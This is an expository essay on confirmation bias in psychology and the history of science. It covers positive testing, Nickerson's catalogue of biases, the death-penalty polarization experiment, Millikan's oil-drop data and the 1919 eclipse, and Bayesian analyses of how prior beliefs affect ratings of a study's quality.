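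Klayman's experiments on choosing questions give his argument less support. The drift depends on people choosing questions whose unfavourable answer would be the stronger evidence. Participants consistently preferred positive tests, but they had no general preference for questions whose answers differed in strength over questions whose answers were equally strong. They did seem to pay attention to how common a feature was under the hypothesis they were testing, which would still lead them to ask about gurgling rather than fire. So the error in judging answers is well established, at least with unfamiliar material, but it is less clear how often people's choice of questions turns that error into confirmation bias.

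### Other ways to combine

Klayman described two more combinations, one of which joins positive testing to the feature-positive effect. In a positive test, the presence of the feature supports the hypothesis and its absence counts against it, so anyone who overvalues presence will overvalue support. Based on the students' estimates for the 85% and 15% feature, this would leave someone who tested "Glom" by asking about that feature 54% confident on average.

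The remaining combination involves the person answering the questions. In conversation, people tend to say "yes" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the truth. An interviewer who asks "Do you enjoy parties?" to find out whether someone is an extravert will therefore hear "yes" from some people who don't enjoy them much, and interviewers apparently don't allow for this. McKenzie points out that this combination can occur only when one person questions another, so it can't explain bias in someone reading an instrument.

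Tendencies can also cancel each other out. Rusconi and McKenzie included a feature that half of Gloms and 2% of Fizos had. A "no" is weak evidence for a Fizo and a "yes" is strong evidence for a Glom, so a person testing "Fizo" who treated the answers as equally strong would become more confident, on average, that it was a Fizo. The students undervalued both answers but gave relatively more weight to "yes", so their errors balanced and their confidence would have averaged about 50%. An observer who looked only at that average would think the students had judged the evidence correctly.

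### Interviews with extraverts

The best-known evidence that people try to confirm their hypotheses about one another comes from Snyder and Swann's *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (1978). In four studies, they asked women to prepare to interview someone. Some participants tested the hypothesis that the person was an extravert, and others tested the hypothesis that the person was an introvert. Participants chose 12 questions from a list of 26 and favoured those likely to elicit signs of the trait they were testing. These questions led the interviewees to behave more as the hypothesis predicted.

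Many of the questions assumed the answer, like the job interviewer's question about keeping calm under pressure. This makes them poor tests and also makes the participants' choices hard to interpret. If an introvert and an extravert can easily give the same answer to a question, a participant's choice of that question is weak evidence about whether they would have preferred a more diagnostic one.

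Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok disagreed with the study and gave people that choice. Doherty and colleagues describe two papers by Trope and Bassok. In the 1982 paper, participants saw how common each feature was in both groups, and they chose questions according to diagnosticity. The 1983 paper used verbal descriptions instead of percentages, with the same result. In 1990, however, Devine, Hirt and Gehrke found that both diagnosticity and the original preference for confirming questions affected people's choices.

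In a 1987 study by Trope and Mackie, participants wrote their own questions to find out which category something belonged to. They wrote diagnostic questions when the experimenters named the alternative category, but not when the experimenters left it open. This fits the creature experiments, in which people did well when the task presented both groups. It also suggests that Snyder and Swann's participants might have asked better questions if they had been thinking about introverts and extraverts together.

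### What there is to measure and to cure

If Klayman is right, no single test can measure a person's confirmation bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* reports that its literature review found no reliable objective measure. It then builds one from Snyder and Swann's task to measure how people weigh evidence. But people doing the task choose questions, so their scores may reflect how they search for evidence instead.

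Teovanović and Berthet, who had found only modest correlations between the biases in search, weighing and memory, called confirmation bias a "multifaceted construct". Berthet and colleagues put more emphasis on what the measurements shared. An earlier version of their paper, *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, raises the possibility that such tasks measure a bias towards positive information rather than confirmation bias. All three of the tasks they adapted, Wason's two puzzles and the interview, encourage positive testing. People who rely heavily on positive tests could score high on all of them, producing a common factor without any general wish to confirm. Low correlations are ambiguous too, because unreliable measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. These results don't settle whether there is one bias or several, but they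 make it unsafe to predict from one task how a person will do on another.

The consequences for correcting these errors are clearer. In their second experiment, Rusconi and McKenzie gave 94 students the same problems but added the percentages for the absence of each feature, so the students could see that 2% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos would say "no". This reduced the feature-positive effect. In the problem where the two answers were equally strong evidence, the gap between the estimates shrank from about 8 points to between 3 and 4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The added percentages helped much less with the 98% and 50% feature. The students now treated the answers as equal, when "no" should have counted for 30 points more, and their average confidence in "Glom" would still have been 57%. Familiar material also helps. McKenzie found in 2006 that people judged answers better when the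 problem concerned the heights of men and women.

Correcting one tendency can make another worse. If someone is asked "Do you organize parties at your home each week?", a "yes" is strong evidence of extraversion, but a "no" is weak evidence against it, because plenty of extraverts don't hold weekly parties. Normally the stronger answer is also the rarer one, so the question favours neither conclusion. Trope and Thompson argued in 1997 that a stereotype can upset this balance by making people expect the stronger answer. Rusconi and McKenzie point out that people who underrate the difference between the answers would then be partly protected from this bias, since they give the expected "yes" less weight than it seems to deserve. Teaching them to give strong answers their full weight without correcting the stereotype could increase their bias.

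## Nickerson's case for one broad bias in many forms

Three years after Klayman divided confirmation bias into separate tendencies, Nickerson grouped them under one generic concept. He uses the term for several narrower concepts that all involve "the inappropriate bolstering of hypotheses or beliefs whose truth is in question". This definition describes the result, a belief stronger than the evidence warrants, but not how people arrive at it. Nickerson thinks any adequate account must cover both the motivated and the unmotivated forms of the bias, because experiments have documented both.

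He also makes the stronger claim that taking a position changes how people reason. Even if they treated the evidence fairly beforehand, their main purpose becomes defending the position. He wonders whether the bias alone might explain a significant share of the disputes between individuals, groups and nations.

### From coloured beads to suicide notes

The least emotional item in Nickerson's catalogue is pseudodiagnosticity. In Doherty and Mynatt's disease problem, people chose to learn more about disease A when they needed a fact about disease B. People also misuse evidence they are given. In experiments from 1969 and 1977, participants saw beads drawn from a bag and judged which of two mixtures the bag held. Sometimes a colour was equally common in both mixtures, so a bead of that colour had a likelihood ratio of 1. Such a bead should not have affected participants' confidence, but it could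 still make them more confident in the mixture they already favoured. Fortune-tellers benefit from the same mistake. A client who hears an accurate description of herself may think only about how likely it would be if the fortune-teller had real powers, and forget that most people would have recognised themselves in it.

Nickerson cites Darley and Gross's videotape of the schoolchild as an example of people seeing what they expect to see. Darley and Gross thought that viewers guessed the girl's ability from her family's circumstances and then interpreted her performance to fit the guess. The ratings don't quite prove this, because two viewers who agreed about every answer she gave could still estimate her ability differently if they started with different expectations.

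Loren and Jean Chapman avoided that difficulty in the late 1960s by showing people drawings of human figures, each paired with two statements about the character of the person who drew it, and arranging the pairs so that drawings and characters were unrelated. Participants still reported the relationships they had expected, an effect psychologists call illusory correlation. Suppose someone assumes that suspicious people draw large eyes, and that half of the artists are suspicious. If half of the suspicious artists and half of the others drew large eyes, there is no correlation. But a quarter of the drawings will still combine large eyes with a suspicious artist, and those drawings will seem to confirm the assumption.

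Nickerson sees the same error in the history of medicine. Physicians bled and purged their patients for centuries, and some of the patients got better. To learn whether the treatment worked, the physicians would have had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. Until the 19th century, physicians had not established how often people recover from certain diseases without treatment.

People also give too much weight to what they learn first. In a 1967 experiment by Peterson and DuCharme, participants sampled coloured chips and estimated the probability that they came from one urn rather than another. The experimenters arranged the sampling so that the first 30 chips favoured one urn, the next 30 favoured the other, and all 60 together favoured neither. For example, if each red chip multiplies the odds on the first urn by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5, then 18 red and 12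 blue chips raise the odds from even to about 11 to 1, and another 12 red and 18 blue bring them back to even. After all 60 chips, participants still tended to favour the urn that the first 30 had supported.

Caution alone doesn't explain this. Someone who underreacted to every chip, as people in the 1960s experiments usually did, would have underreacted to both halves and still finished at even odds. The result is hard to reconcile with McKenzie's view that interpretation alone doesn't produce confirmation bias, because the participants did not choose which evidence to see and the right answer was easy to calculate. They may have stopped paying attention after the first 30 chips, but that explanation fits less well with a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, who showed people a badly blurred picture and gradually brought it into focus, asking at each step what it was. People who had formed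 a wrong idea early on kept it even when the picture was clear enough for someone seeing it for the first time to recognise.

Nickerson's catalogue includes belief perseverance, which means keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. As the participants made their choices, the experimenters told some that they were doing far better than average and others that they were doing far worse. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed that they had fixed this feedback in advance. Participants who had been told they were good at the task still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they were bad at it. The same thing happened with observers who had only watched the task and the explanation that followed.

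Nisbett and Ross suggested that the feedback prompts people to look for other evidence. A woman who hears that she is good at judging such notes may recall that her friends confide in her. When the experimenter admits that the scores were invented, she still has the memory. The memory is real evidence, though weak, so telling her to ignore it would be odd. Her mistake is to forget that she looked for it because of the scores, and that she would have looked for something else if they had been bad.

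### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied views on the death penalty, which many people feel strongly about, whereas few have strong feelings about coloured chips or blurred pictures. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), who describe the design in detail, the experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm and consistent opinions, half supporters of capital punishment and half opponents.

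Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states. The experimenters varied the order of the results and the method paired with each, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

The students first saw a card with only the result of a study, and rated how far it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. Next they read a description of the method along with criticisms of it, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an explanation, and rated the change in their views again. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

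Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and gave the opposing study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. The ratings for how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Here is how far the students said that their support for capital punishment had changed, with positive numbers for greater support:

| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
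|---|---|---|
| Result only, deterrence found | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only, no deterrence found | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full details and criticisms, deterrence found | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full details and criticisms, no deterrence found | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies in full | +1.5 | −1.7 |

When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read only a study's results, both groups shifted towards what it had found. After they read the study's details and criticisms of it, supporters said that a study finding no deterrence had left them more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said that a study finding deterrence had left them more opposed. Both groups had read the same mixed evidence, yet they reported moving further apart, which Lord and colleagues called attitude polarization.

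People can say their opinions have hardened when they haven't, so later researchers asked for people's opinions before and after they saw the evidence and compared the answers. Guess and Coppock list five replications between 1985 and 2012 and report that no replication using this direct comparison has found polarization.

In 2014 they also repeated the original procedure online with 118 people, and the ratings were almost the same as in the 1970s. Supporters rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than the other's, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. The self-reports also diverged, by more than before (+2.6 for supporters and −3.1 for opponents). But these 118 people were one group in a larger experiment that randomly assigned participants to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Across those groups, both supporters and opponents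 moved towards whichever side the evidence favoured. The 1979 experiment had no such comparison, because every student read one study on each side.

So the agreement effect, the tendency to rate a study as better made when its result matches one's own belief, is well established, but the polarization is not. This matters for Nickerson, who cites the experiment to show that two people with opposite views can examine the same evidence and both come away with stronger opinions. The agreement effect is, or at least looks like, a milder form of partiality, because readers can think a study poor and still shift their opinion slightly toward its conclusion.

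### Millikan's oil drops

Nickerson argues that scientists are also prone to confirmation bias. He quotes the mathematician George Polya, who thought that scientists, unlike ordinary people, look for cases that conflict with their conjectures. Nickerson replies that the history of science contains many exceptions. Louis Pasteur, for instance, refused to accept or publish results of his own experiments that seemed to show life arising spontaneously. Nickerson's best-known example is the physicist Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron. According to Nickerson, Millikan published only 58 of his 107 observations and omitted those that did not fit his hypothesis.

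The American Physical Society's *August, 1913* describes Millikan's experiment, in which tiny drops of oil picked up electric charge from the air in a chamber. Millikan timed each drop as it fell and rose in an electric field, and calculated its charge from the times. His notebooks are embarrassing beside the published paper. *Flirting with Fraud* (Allchin, 1992) quotes remarks from them such as "Publish this Beautiful one" and "Error high will not use". Millikan was evidently calculating the charge as he went and comparing it with the value he expected.

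Allchin counts 175 drops in the notebooks. Millikan published none of the first 68, which leaves the 107 that Nickerson mentions. Allchin infers that Millikan was still getting the apparatus to work during those early runs, and he left out fewer drops as he became more skilled. Millikan had reasons for many of the exclusions that did not depend on the result. Air currents disturbed some drops, others may have been two drops stuck together, and a dozen needed a correction to the formula that Millikan did not trust. He rejected some drops without calculating their charge. He crossed out one note reading "Beauty Publish" and wrote that Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles, had interfered.

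The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin recalculated the electron's charge from various selections of Millikan's raw data, and the value hardly changed. He also found that Millikan had discarded both favorable and unfavorable results. *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (Goodstein, 2000) also defends him.

These findings refute the simple story that Millikan kept the results that fitted and threw away the rest, but they do not clear him completely. Leaving out drops because they are "too high by 1%" makes the remaining ones agree better than they should, and Franklin accepts that the selection may have made the measurement look more precise than it was. A mild bias towards the expected value would also overstate the precision. Millikan also claimed in 1913 that his table was "not a selected group of drops" but included every drop from 60 consecutive days. This was false, and he presumably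 knew it, since he kept the notebooks himself. If he did, the claim was not an instance of confirmation bias under Nickerson's definition, which requires the bias to be unwitting.

### The eclipse of 1919

The second famous case is the first successful test of Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein had predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), while a Newtonian calculation gave half as much. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun. Arthur Eddington, an enthusiast for relativity, led one to Principe, off West Africa. Astronomers from the Royal Greenwich Observatory took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil.

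The better Sobral telescope gave 1.98 arcseconds and Eddington's gave 1.61. The third, a wide-field instrument called an astrograph, gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, and the final report set that result aside. Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and eclipses*, argued that the astronomers had no good grounds for this and that Eddington was biased. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch popularised the charge. Nickerson relies on their account, in which Eddington used Einstein's theory to decide which photographs to count. He also repeats a claim that the measurement error was as large as the effect, and concludes that the episode suggests "a confirmation bias of considerable strength".

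Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, shows from the correspondence that the Greenwich team analysed the Sobral photographs independently of Eddington, under Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal. Eddington certainly had a preferred result, since he was relieved when Dyson wrote to him that the better telescope had given the full deflection. But the decision to drop the astrograph's results must have been Dyson's, and according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm.

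Dyson also had a reason that was plainly visible on the plates. The astrograph had lost focus during the eclipse, smearing its star images, and the observers noticed this in Brazil, long before anyone had measured a deflection. The figure of 0.93 assumed that the instrument's magnification had also changed. If it had only lost focus, the same plates gave 1.52. In 1979 the Greenwich observatory remeasured Sobral plates with modern equipment, and the astrograph gave 1.55.

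Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, reanalysed the statistics. Earman and Glymour had judged the astrograph about as reliable as Eddington's telescope because the two had similar margins of error, 0.48 and 0.44 arcseconds. But the 0.48 only measured how far the astrograph's plates differed from one another. A distorted mirror can shift every plate in the same direction, which comparing the plates will not reveal. Eddington's margin included an allowance for such errors, and his plates differed from one another by only 0.22. When Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody combined all three sets of data, every standard method of weighting gave a result slightly above Einstein's value. The better Sobral telescope's result alone had a margin of 0.18 and differed from the Newtonian prediction by six times that amount, so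 the claim that the error was as large as the effect is wrong.

The philosopher Samuel Schindler argued in 2013 that Kennefick's defence fails against Earman and Glymour, but he wrote before the new calculation. The Greenwich team did reject the astrograph after learning what it showed, and nobody can say whether they would have been as strict if the blurred plates had given 1.75 and the sharp ones 0.87. Still, the rejection had an independent reason, came from a man who leaned against the conclusion it supported, and did not change the answer. It is hard to see what would have justified the exclusion better, except a rule written down beforehand.

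### Looking for cases that fit

Neither episode is now good evidence of a strong bias, and how Nickerson found them is a problem for the rest of his historical list. He was looking for scientists who clung to their beliefs, and he found many. Galileo would not accept that the Moon causes the tides, and Lord Kelvin never accepted that atoms have parts. But gathering such cases is a positive test, with the weakness that Klayman and Ha described. It can show that some scientists cling to their beliefs, but to learn how common this is, one would also need to count the scientists who changed their minds promptly, and people seldom tell stories about them.

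One would also need to know how many such stories to expect if scientists weighed evidence fairly. If nine out of ten startling new claims are false, a sensible physicist who doubts all ten will be right nine times, and a review of confirmation bias will cite the one time she was wrong.

Nickerson gives an example of this danger. In the 19th century, Charles Smyth measured the Great Pyramid in every way he could think of and found that its base was 365 times the width of a casing stone, and that a billion times the pyramid's height was roughly the distance to the Sun. Martin Gardner remarked that anyone free to juggle so many measurements would be bound to find some impressive coincidences, and the history of science offers at least as much material to choose from.

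The experiments provide stronger evidence, because most of them compare groups that differ only in what the experimenters told them. An experimenter who gives flattering scores to some participants and discouraging scores to others can count everyone, including those who disregarded the scores. The case for the bias therefore rests mainly on laboratory experiments, in which few of the participants were scientists.

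### One bias or a family of errors

Nickerson's catalogue may not describe a single bias. His definition is broad enough to include errors that may have little to do with favouring a hypothesis. In one study he cites, physicians examined patients at a walk-in clinic and estimated how likely each was to have pneumonia. Only about 20% of the patients they thought 80% to 90% likely to have it did. The physicians were far too confident, but they could have made this error simply by forgetting how rare pneumonia is. Nickerson also describes the witch trials of early modern Europe, where some courts adopted special rules of evidence that made acquittal almost impossible, as confirmation bias at the level of a whole society. But the courts adopted those rules openly and on purpose, which is closer to advocacy than to unwitting bias.

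If one bias lay behind all the forms, people prone to one form should also be prone to the others. The evidence on this is thin. Studies by Teovanović and Berthet and by Berthet and colleagues reached mixed conclusions, and their tests covered only a small part of Nickerson's catalogue. Participants did not have to give up a discredited belief, judge a correlation, or read a study about capital punishment that contradicted their views.

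For now it seems safer to speak of a family of errors with a similar effect. Nickerson could accept most of this, since he never claimed that the forms had a single cause, and he thinks both motives and limits of thought are probably involved. So he and Klayman disagree less than it seems. Klayman asks which habits, in which combinations, leave people overconfident, while Nickerson is impressed by how often they end up that way. The difference matters most to someone who wants to reduce these errors. Showing people the percentages for both answers helped a little with the Gloms and Fizos, but there is no obvious reason it should help a person who has just learned that a flattering test score was made up.

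## The Bayesian case for doubting surprising results

Someone whose bathroom scales show that she has lost 20 kilograms overnight will conclude that the scales are broken, though she would have trusted them if they had shown her usual weight. Nobody would accuse her of confirmation bias. A scientist who reads that an experiment has contradicted a well-supported theory is in a similar position. Experiments can go wrong in ways the published report doesn't mention, and a result that is very unlikely to be true is evidence that something did go wrong. So the agreement effect, in which people rate a study as better made when they agree with its result, need not be an error.

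Even Lord, Ross and Lepper had "no real quarrel" with people who infer that studies supporting their expectations are better than studies contradicting them (quoted in Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014, *Belief polarization is not always irrational*). They gave virgin births and herbal cures for cancer as examples of reports that deserve suspicion.

In 1983, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom questioned several supposed biases, concluding that psychologists had used the name "confirmation bias" for several distinct phenomena and that in some cases "there may be no bias at all". Jonathan Koehler applied Bayes' rule to scientists in *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality* (1993), which also reports an experiment and a survey that found the agreement effect. MacCoun, citing Koehler, gives two conditions for a defensible judgment. The reader must soundly estimate how diagnostic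 the evidence is, and must combine that estimate coherently with the prior probability, which is harder than it looks.

### Rating a study by its result

Suppose a study is sound with probability 0.7. A sound study gives a positive result 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. An unsound study, perhaps one with contaminated samples, gives a positive result 50% of the time either way, so its result provides no evidence about the hypothesis. Two readers accept these figures but start with different priors for the hypothesis: 0.9 for the believer and 0.01 for the sceptic.

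The table shows how many positive results each reader would expect from 20,000 studies like this one.

| Source of the positive result | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Sound study, true hypothesis | 10,080 | 112 |
| Sound study, false hypothesis | 70 | 693 |
| Unsound study, true hypothesis | 2,700 | 30 |
| Unsound study, false hypothesis | 300 | 2,970 |
| Total | 13,150 | 3,805 |

The sceptic expects only 200 of the 20,000 hypotheses to be true. Sound studies will test 140 of these and get 112 positive results. They will also test 13,860 false hypotheses and get 693 false alarms. But the 6,000 unsound studies will give 3,000 positive results, so most of the positive results she expects to see come from unsound studies. The general rule is:

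P(sound given positive) = P(sound) × P(positive given sound) / P(positive)

After a positive result, the sceptic should give the study a 0.21 probability of being sound (805 in 3,805), and the believer should give it 0.77 (10,150 in 13,150). After a negative result, the probabilities would be 0.81 for the sceptic and 0.56 for the believer. Each reader considers the study more likely to be sound when the result agrees with her belief, although neither cares whether the hypothesis is true.

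A reader whose prior was 0.6 would not change her rating. She would expect both sound and unsound studies to give a positive result half the time, so the result would not help her tell them apart.

### Counting the prior twice

The two readers should disagree about the study's quality but give its result the same weight. Once we allow for the chance that the study is unsound, a positive result has a probability of 71% if the hypothesis is true and 18.5% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.8 for both readers, but it would be 16 if they were certain that the study was sound. The believer's confidence in the hypothesis should rise from 90% to 97%, and the sceptic's from 1% to about 3.7%.

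Suppose the sceptic now decides that the study is probably unsound, lowers her probability that it is sound from 0.7 to 0.21, and recalculates her belief in the hypothesis, starting again from 1%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.8 to 1.4, and her belief rises only to about 1.4%. She has counted her prior twice, first to lower her rating of the study and then, through that rating, to discount its result. The ratio of 3.8 already allowed for the risk that the study was unsound, so she had no reason to discount the result further.

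The difference between 3.7% and 1.4% grows as the sceptic reads more positive studies. After four from unconnected laboratories, she should be 69% confident in the hypothesis, but if she discounts each study twice, she will be only 4% confident.

The sceptic can properly use the lowered rating to judge new evidence from the same laboratory. If a laboratory's soundness is lasting, the sceptic should start from a rating of 0.21 when it reports on an unrelated question, and the believer should start from 0.77. Both would then be reasoning correctly in giving a positive result different likelihood ratios, 1.4 for the sceptic and 4.8 for the believer.

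An extreme way of protecting a belief is to ignore all evidence against it. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly discusses a puzzle about this from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If capital punishment deters murder, any evidence that it doesn't must be misleading. It seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence, so someone who justifiably believes in deterrence seems entitled to ignore everything that counts against it. Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's solution, which is that the person may no longer be justified in her belief once she has seen the new evidence, and then she has lost her reason for calling that evidence misleading.

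Kelly adds that this kind of dogmatism makes people's beliefs depend on the order in which they receive evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist will believe whichever she asked first, even if she chose that one only because the office was nearer. Counting the prior twice causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a reader who is 50% confident in a hypothesis reads one positive and one negative study of the kind described above, from different laboratories. She should end up 58% confident whichever she reads first. If she counts her prior twice, she will end up at 58% if she reads the positive study first, but at 46% if she reads the negative one first.

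### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In these examples, a positive result always moves the believer and the sceptic in the same direction. Jern and colleagues show that people can rationally move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Suppose Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is. Alice will become more confident that Smith is the stronger player, and Bob that Jones is.

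They apply this idea to the death-penalty experiment, in which supporters and opponents each read one study for and one against it and reported moving further apart. In their model, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't. Each also thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts take the opposite view. Both assume that 90% of studies will point to the truth if the experts are right. If the experts are wrong, their bias will counteract the facts, and studies will be equally likely to support either side.

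On these assumptions, two studies will disagree 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. Alice and Bob can therefore both take a disagreement between studies as a sign that the experts are wrong. Alice's confidence that the death penalty works then rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's confidence in the opposite view rises by the same amount.

The calculation is correct, but the assumption about experts doesn't fit the experiment well. According to MacCoun, both groups of students believed that the existing evidence favoured their own side, so they probably expected most experts to agree with them. If Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts agree with her, the same two studies should lower her confidence from 80% to 69%. Jern and colleagues claim only that explanations like theirs are possible, and that the experiment therefore doesn't prove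 irrationality. There may also be less polarization to explain than they thought. In several later experiments, researchers found polarization only when they asked people how much their views had changed, though MacCoun cites one, on the Kennedy assassination, that also found it by measuring opinions directly.

Their second explanation relies on the fact that a belief such as "the death penalty works" covers several possibilities, from a moderate effect to a very strong one. It does not depend on what anyone thinks of the experts. They illustrate it with a doctor who is choosing between four invented diseases. She gives disease L1 a 40% chance, L2 25%, Y2 30% and Y1 5%. The two L diseases need the same treatment, so she mainly needs to know whether the patient has one of them, and she starts out 65% sure of it. A test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the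 time. If one test indicates L1 and another indicates Y1, at least one of them must be wrong. L1 was eight times as likely as Y1 before the tests, so the Y1 result is more likely to be the wrong one. The doctor's confidence in an L disease therefore rises to 82%, even though one test indicated an L disease and the other a Y disease.

Jern and colleagues gave 417 people problems of this kind. Participants saw a chart of how common the four diseases were, judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, and judged again after seeing two conflicting test results. Sometimes the conflict should have made them more certain and sometimes less. In a control condition, the tests identified only the class of disease, so the results should have cancelled each other out.

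The experimenters reminded some participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate. When these participants should have become more certain, 43% did, compared with 22% of the control group. When they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. Without the reminder, the most common response when people should have become more certain was to become less certain. The experiment shows that conflicting evidence can strengthen people's beliefs for good reasons on a subject they have no feelings about, but it doesn't show that people reason this way about capital punishment.

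Lord and colleagues thought that their participants' "sin" was to use evidence "already processed in a biased manner" to support the belief that had justified the processing. Jern and colleagues reply that this is not always a sin. The doctor distrusts a test because of what she believes, and then believes it more strongly, but she avoids the double counting that misled the sceptic. She works out which test is wrong and which disease is present in a single calculation that uses her prior once. She also allows for a small chance that the test she distrusts is right. A reader who dismisses an unwelcome study altogether makes no such allowance and will become too confident.

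### Bias as an error on average

Hahn and Harris go further and question what psychologists mean by bias. In statistics, a method is biased if its errors have a consistent direction when averaged over many cases, so one wrong answer doesn't show bias. A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If a strange coin lands heads three times out of three, the simplest estimate is that it always lands heads. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible proportion of heads as equally likely would estimate 80%. Her estimates will tend to be too close to 50%, but over many such coins they will be more accurate on average than the simple estimates.

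Experimenters can also mistake sound reasoning for bias if they don't calculate what sound reasoning would produce. Hahn and Harris give the example of research on optimism, in which people compare their own risk of some misfortune with the average person's. A group can seem too optimistic because most of its members say that their risk is below average, even when they are right. Suppose that a disease mainly affects the 5% of people with a family history of it. A class of 20 students has a 36% chance of including none of these people, and then all 20 can truthfully say that their risk is below average.

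Hahn and Harris make a similar complaint about research on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. In many of these experiments, the researchers change something they consider irrelevant and count any effect on people's beliefs as bias. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, for example, proposed a "neutral evidence principle", which says that evenly mixed evidence should not change anyone's beliefs. Hahn and Harris reject this principle. They argue that a surprising report lowers trust in its source, so people with opposing views will trust the source differently, and the report need not be equally strong evidence for both.

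The last step doesn't follow. The believer and the sceptic rated the study very differently, at 0.77 and 0.21, but its result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 for both. People can rationally give a report different weights only if they already differed about something besides the hypothesis, such as how far to trust the source. They often do. A scientist who considers several of a laboratory's earlier results absurd has good reason to trust its next one less than a colleague who believed them all would. So Hahn and Harris are right that Baron's principle can fail, but disagreement about the hypothesis isn't enough to make it fail.

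They also argue that distrusting sources of surprising claims can mislead some people and still serve most people well. They cite a 2013 simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which artificial agents received information directly from the world and from one another, and used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs and their trust in each other. Most converged on the truth, but some ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed. This supports the idea that such distrust can be useful on average, but it is less reassuring for an individual scientist, because an agent in the mistaken group would have no obvious way of knowing it.

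### Where the prior comes from

The sceptic's rating of 0.21 is only as reliable as her prior of 0.01. Hahn and Harris defend the use of priors because priors summarize past evidence. If a century of careful experiments has failed to find an effect, a scientist who doubts the first report of it is drawing on those experiments. But a person can also reach a prior of 0.01 through wishful thinking, loyalty to a teacher or a careless reading of earlier studies, and Bayes' rule gives the same result however the prior was chosen. If a fair reading of the earlier evidence would have given the sceptic a prior of 0.30, she should think the new study sound with probability 0.56.

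Past double counting is especially hard to detect because it becomes part of the prior. The sceptic who discounted four positive studies twice is now 4% confident in the hypothesis. If a fifth study is also positive, she will correctly calculate from that prior that the study has a 27% chance of being sound. If she had handled the first four properly, the figure would be 73%. A critic who examined only her assessment of the fifth study would find no error.

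MacCoun thinks priors cannot excuse everything. The readers in the example agreed on how diagnostic the evidence was, but much of the research he reviews suggests to him that people also misjudge this.

### How to tell reasonable doubt from bias

Two studies with identical descriptions of their methods can deserve different ratings, because readers are also judging whether something went wrong that the descriptions don't reveal. This defence doesn't extend to the features that are described. A study's results don't change the size of its sample or the quality of its method for choosing which states to compare. In the death-penalty experiment, one supporter praised the careful selection of states in a study that found deterrence. Another supporter, who read that the same method had found no deterrence, complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". At least one of them misjudged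 the selection of states, even if both had a reasonable hunch about the study as a whole.

Asking readers "How good is this study?" is a poor way to detect bias, because rational readers with different prior beliefs can give different answers. It would be better to ask how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. Readers who agree about the method and its risks of error should give the same figures, whatever they believe about the hypothesis. An experimenter could collect these figures for each possible result before revealing the actual one, so that nobody could adjust them to suit it.

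Another possible test is whether readers notice the same mistake equally often. The psychologist Michael Mahoney found by accident that reviewers were more likely to spot a typographical error in a manuscript when they disliked its results. Every copy contained the same error, but the reviewers may have read the unwelcome manuscripts more closely. Kelly describes evidence that people are better at finding fallacies in arguments whose conclusions they reject, and anyone with limited time might sensibly spend more of it checking surprising claims.

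Unequal checking does harm when readers forget to allow for it. Suppose that half of all papers contain a serious mistake, and that a close reading finds 80% of these mistakes while a quick reading finds 20%. A paper that passes a close reading has a 17% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 44% for a paper that passes a quick one. A reader who checks unwelcome papers closely and welcome ones quickly, then treats all the papers that pass as equally reliable, will trust the welcome ones too much. Like some of Klayman's combinations, this pairs a defensible way of searching with a mistaken interpretation of the results. Mahoney's result shows that the reviewers searched unequally, but it can't show whether they allowed for it.

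MacCoun describes a 1992 study by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which students took a test for a fictitious enzyme that they believed could be dangerous. Those who tested positive scrutinized the test more and were more than twice as likely to repeat it. The extra checking could be reasonable if the result surprised them. But they also thought the disease was less serious and more common than students who tested negative did, and MacCoun takes this as evidence that they were defending themselves against bad news. His interpretation is plausible but not conclusive, because a healthy person who learns that she has a condition gains a little evidence that it is common and mild. It therefore matters how far the students' opinions moved.

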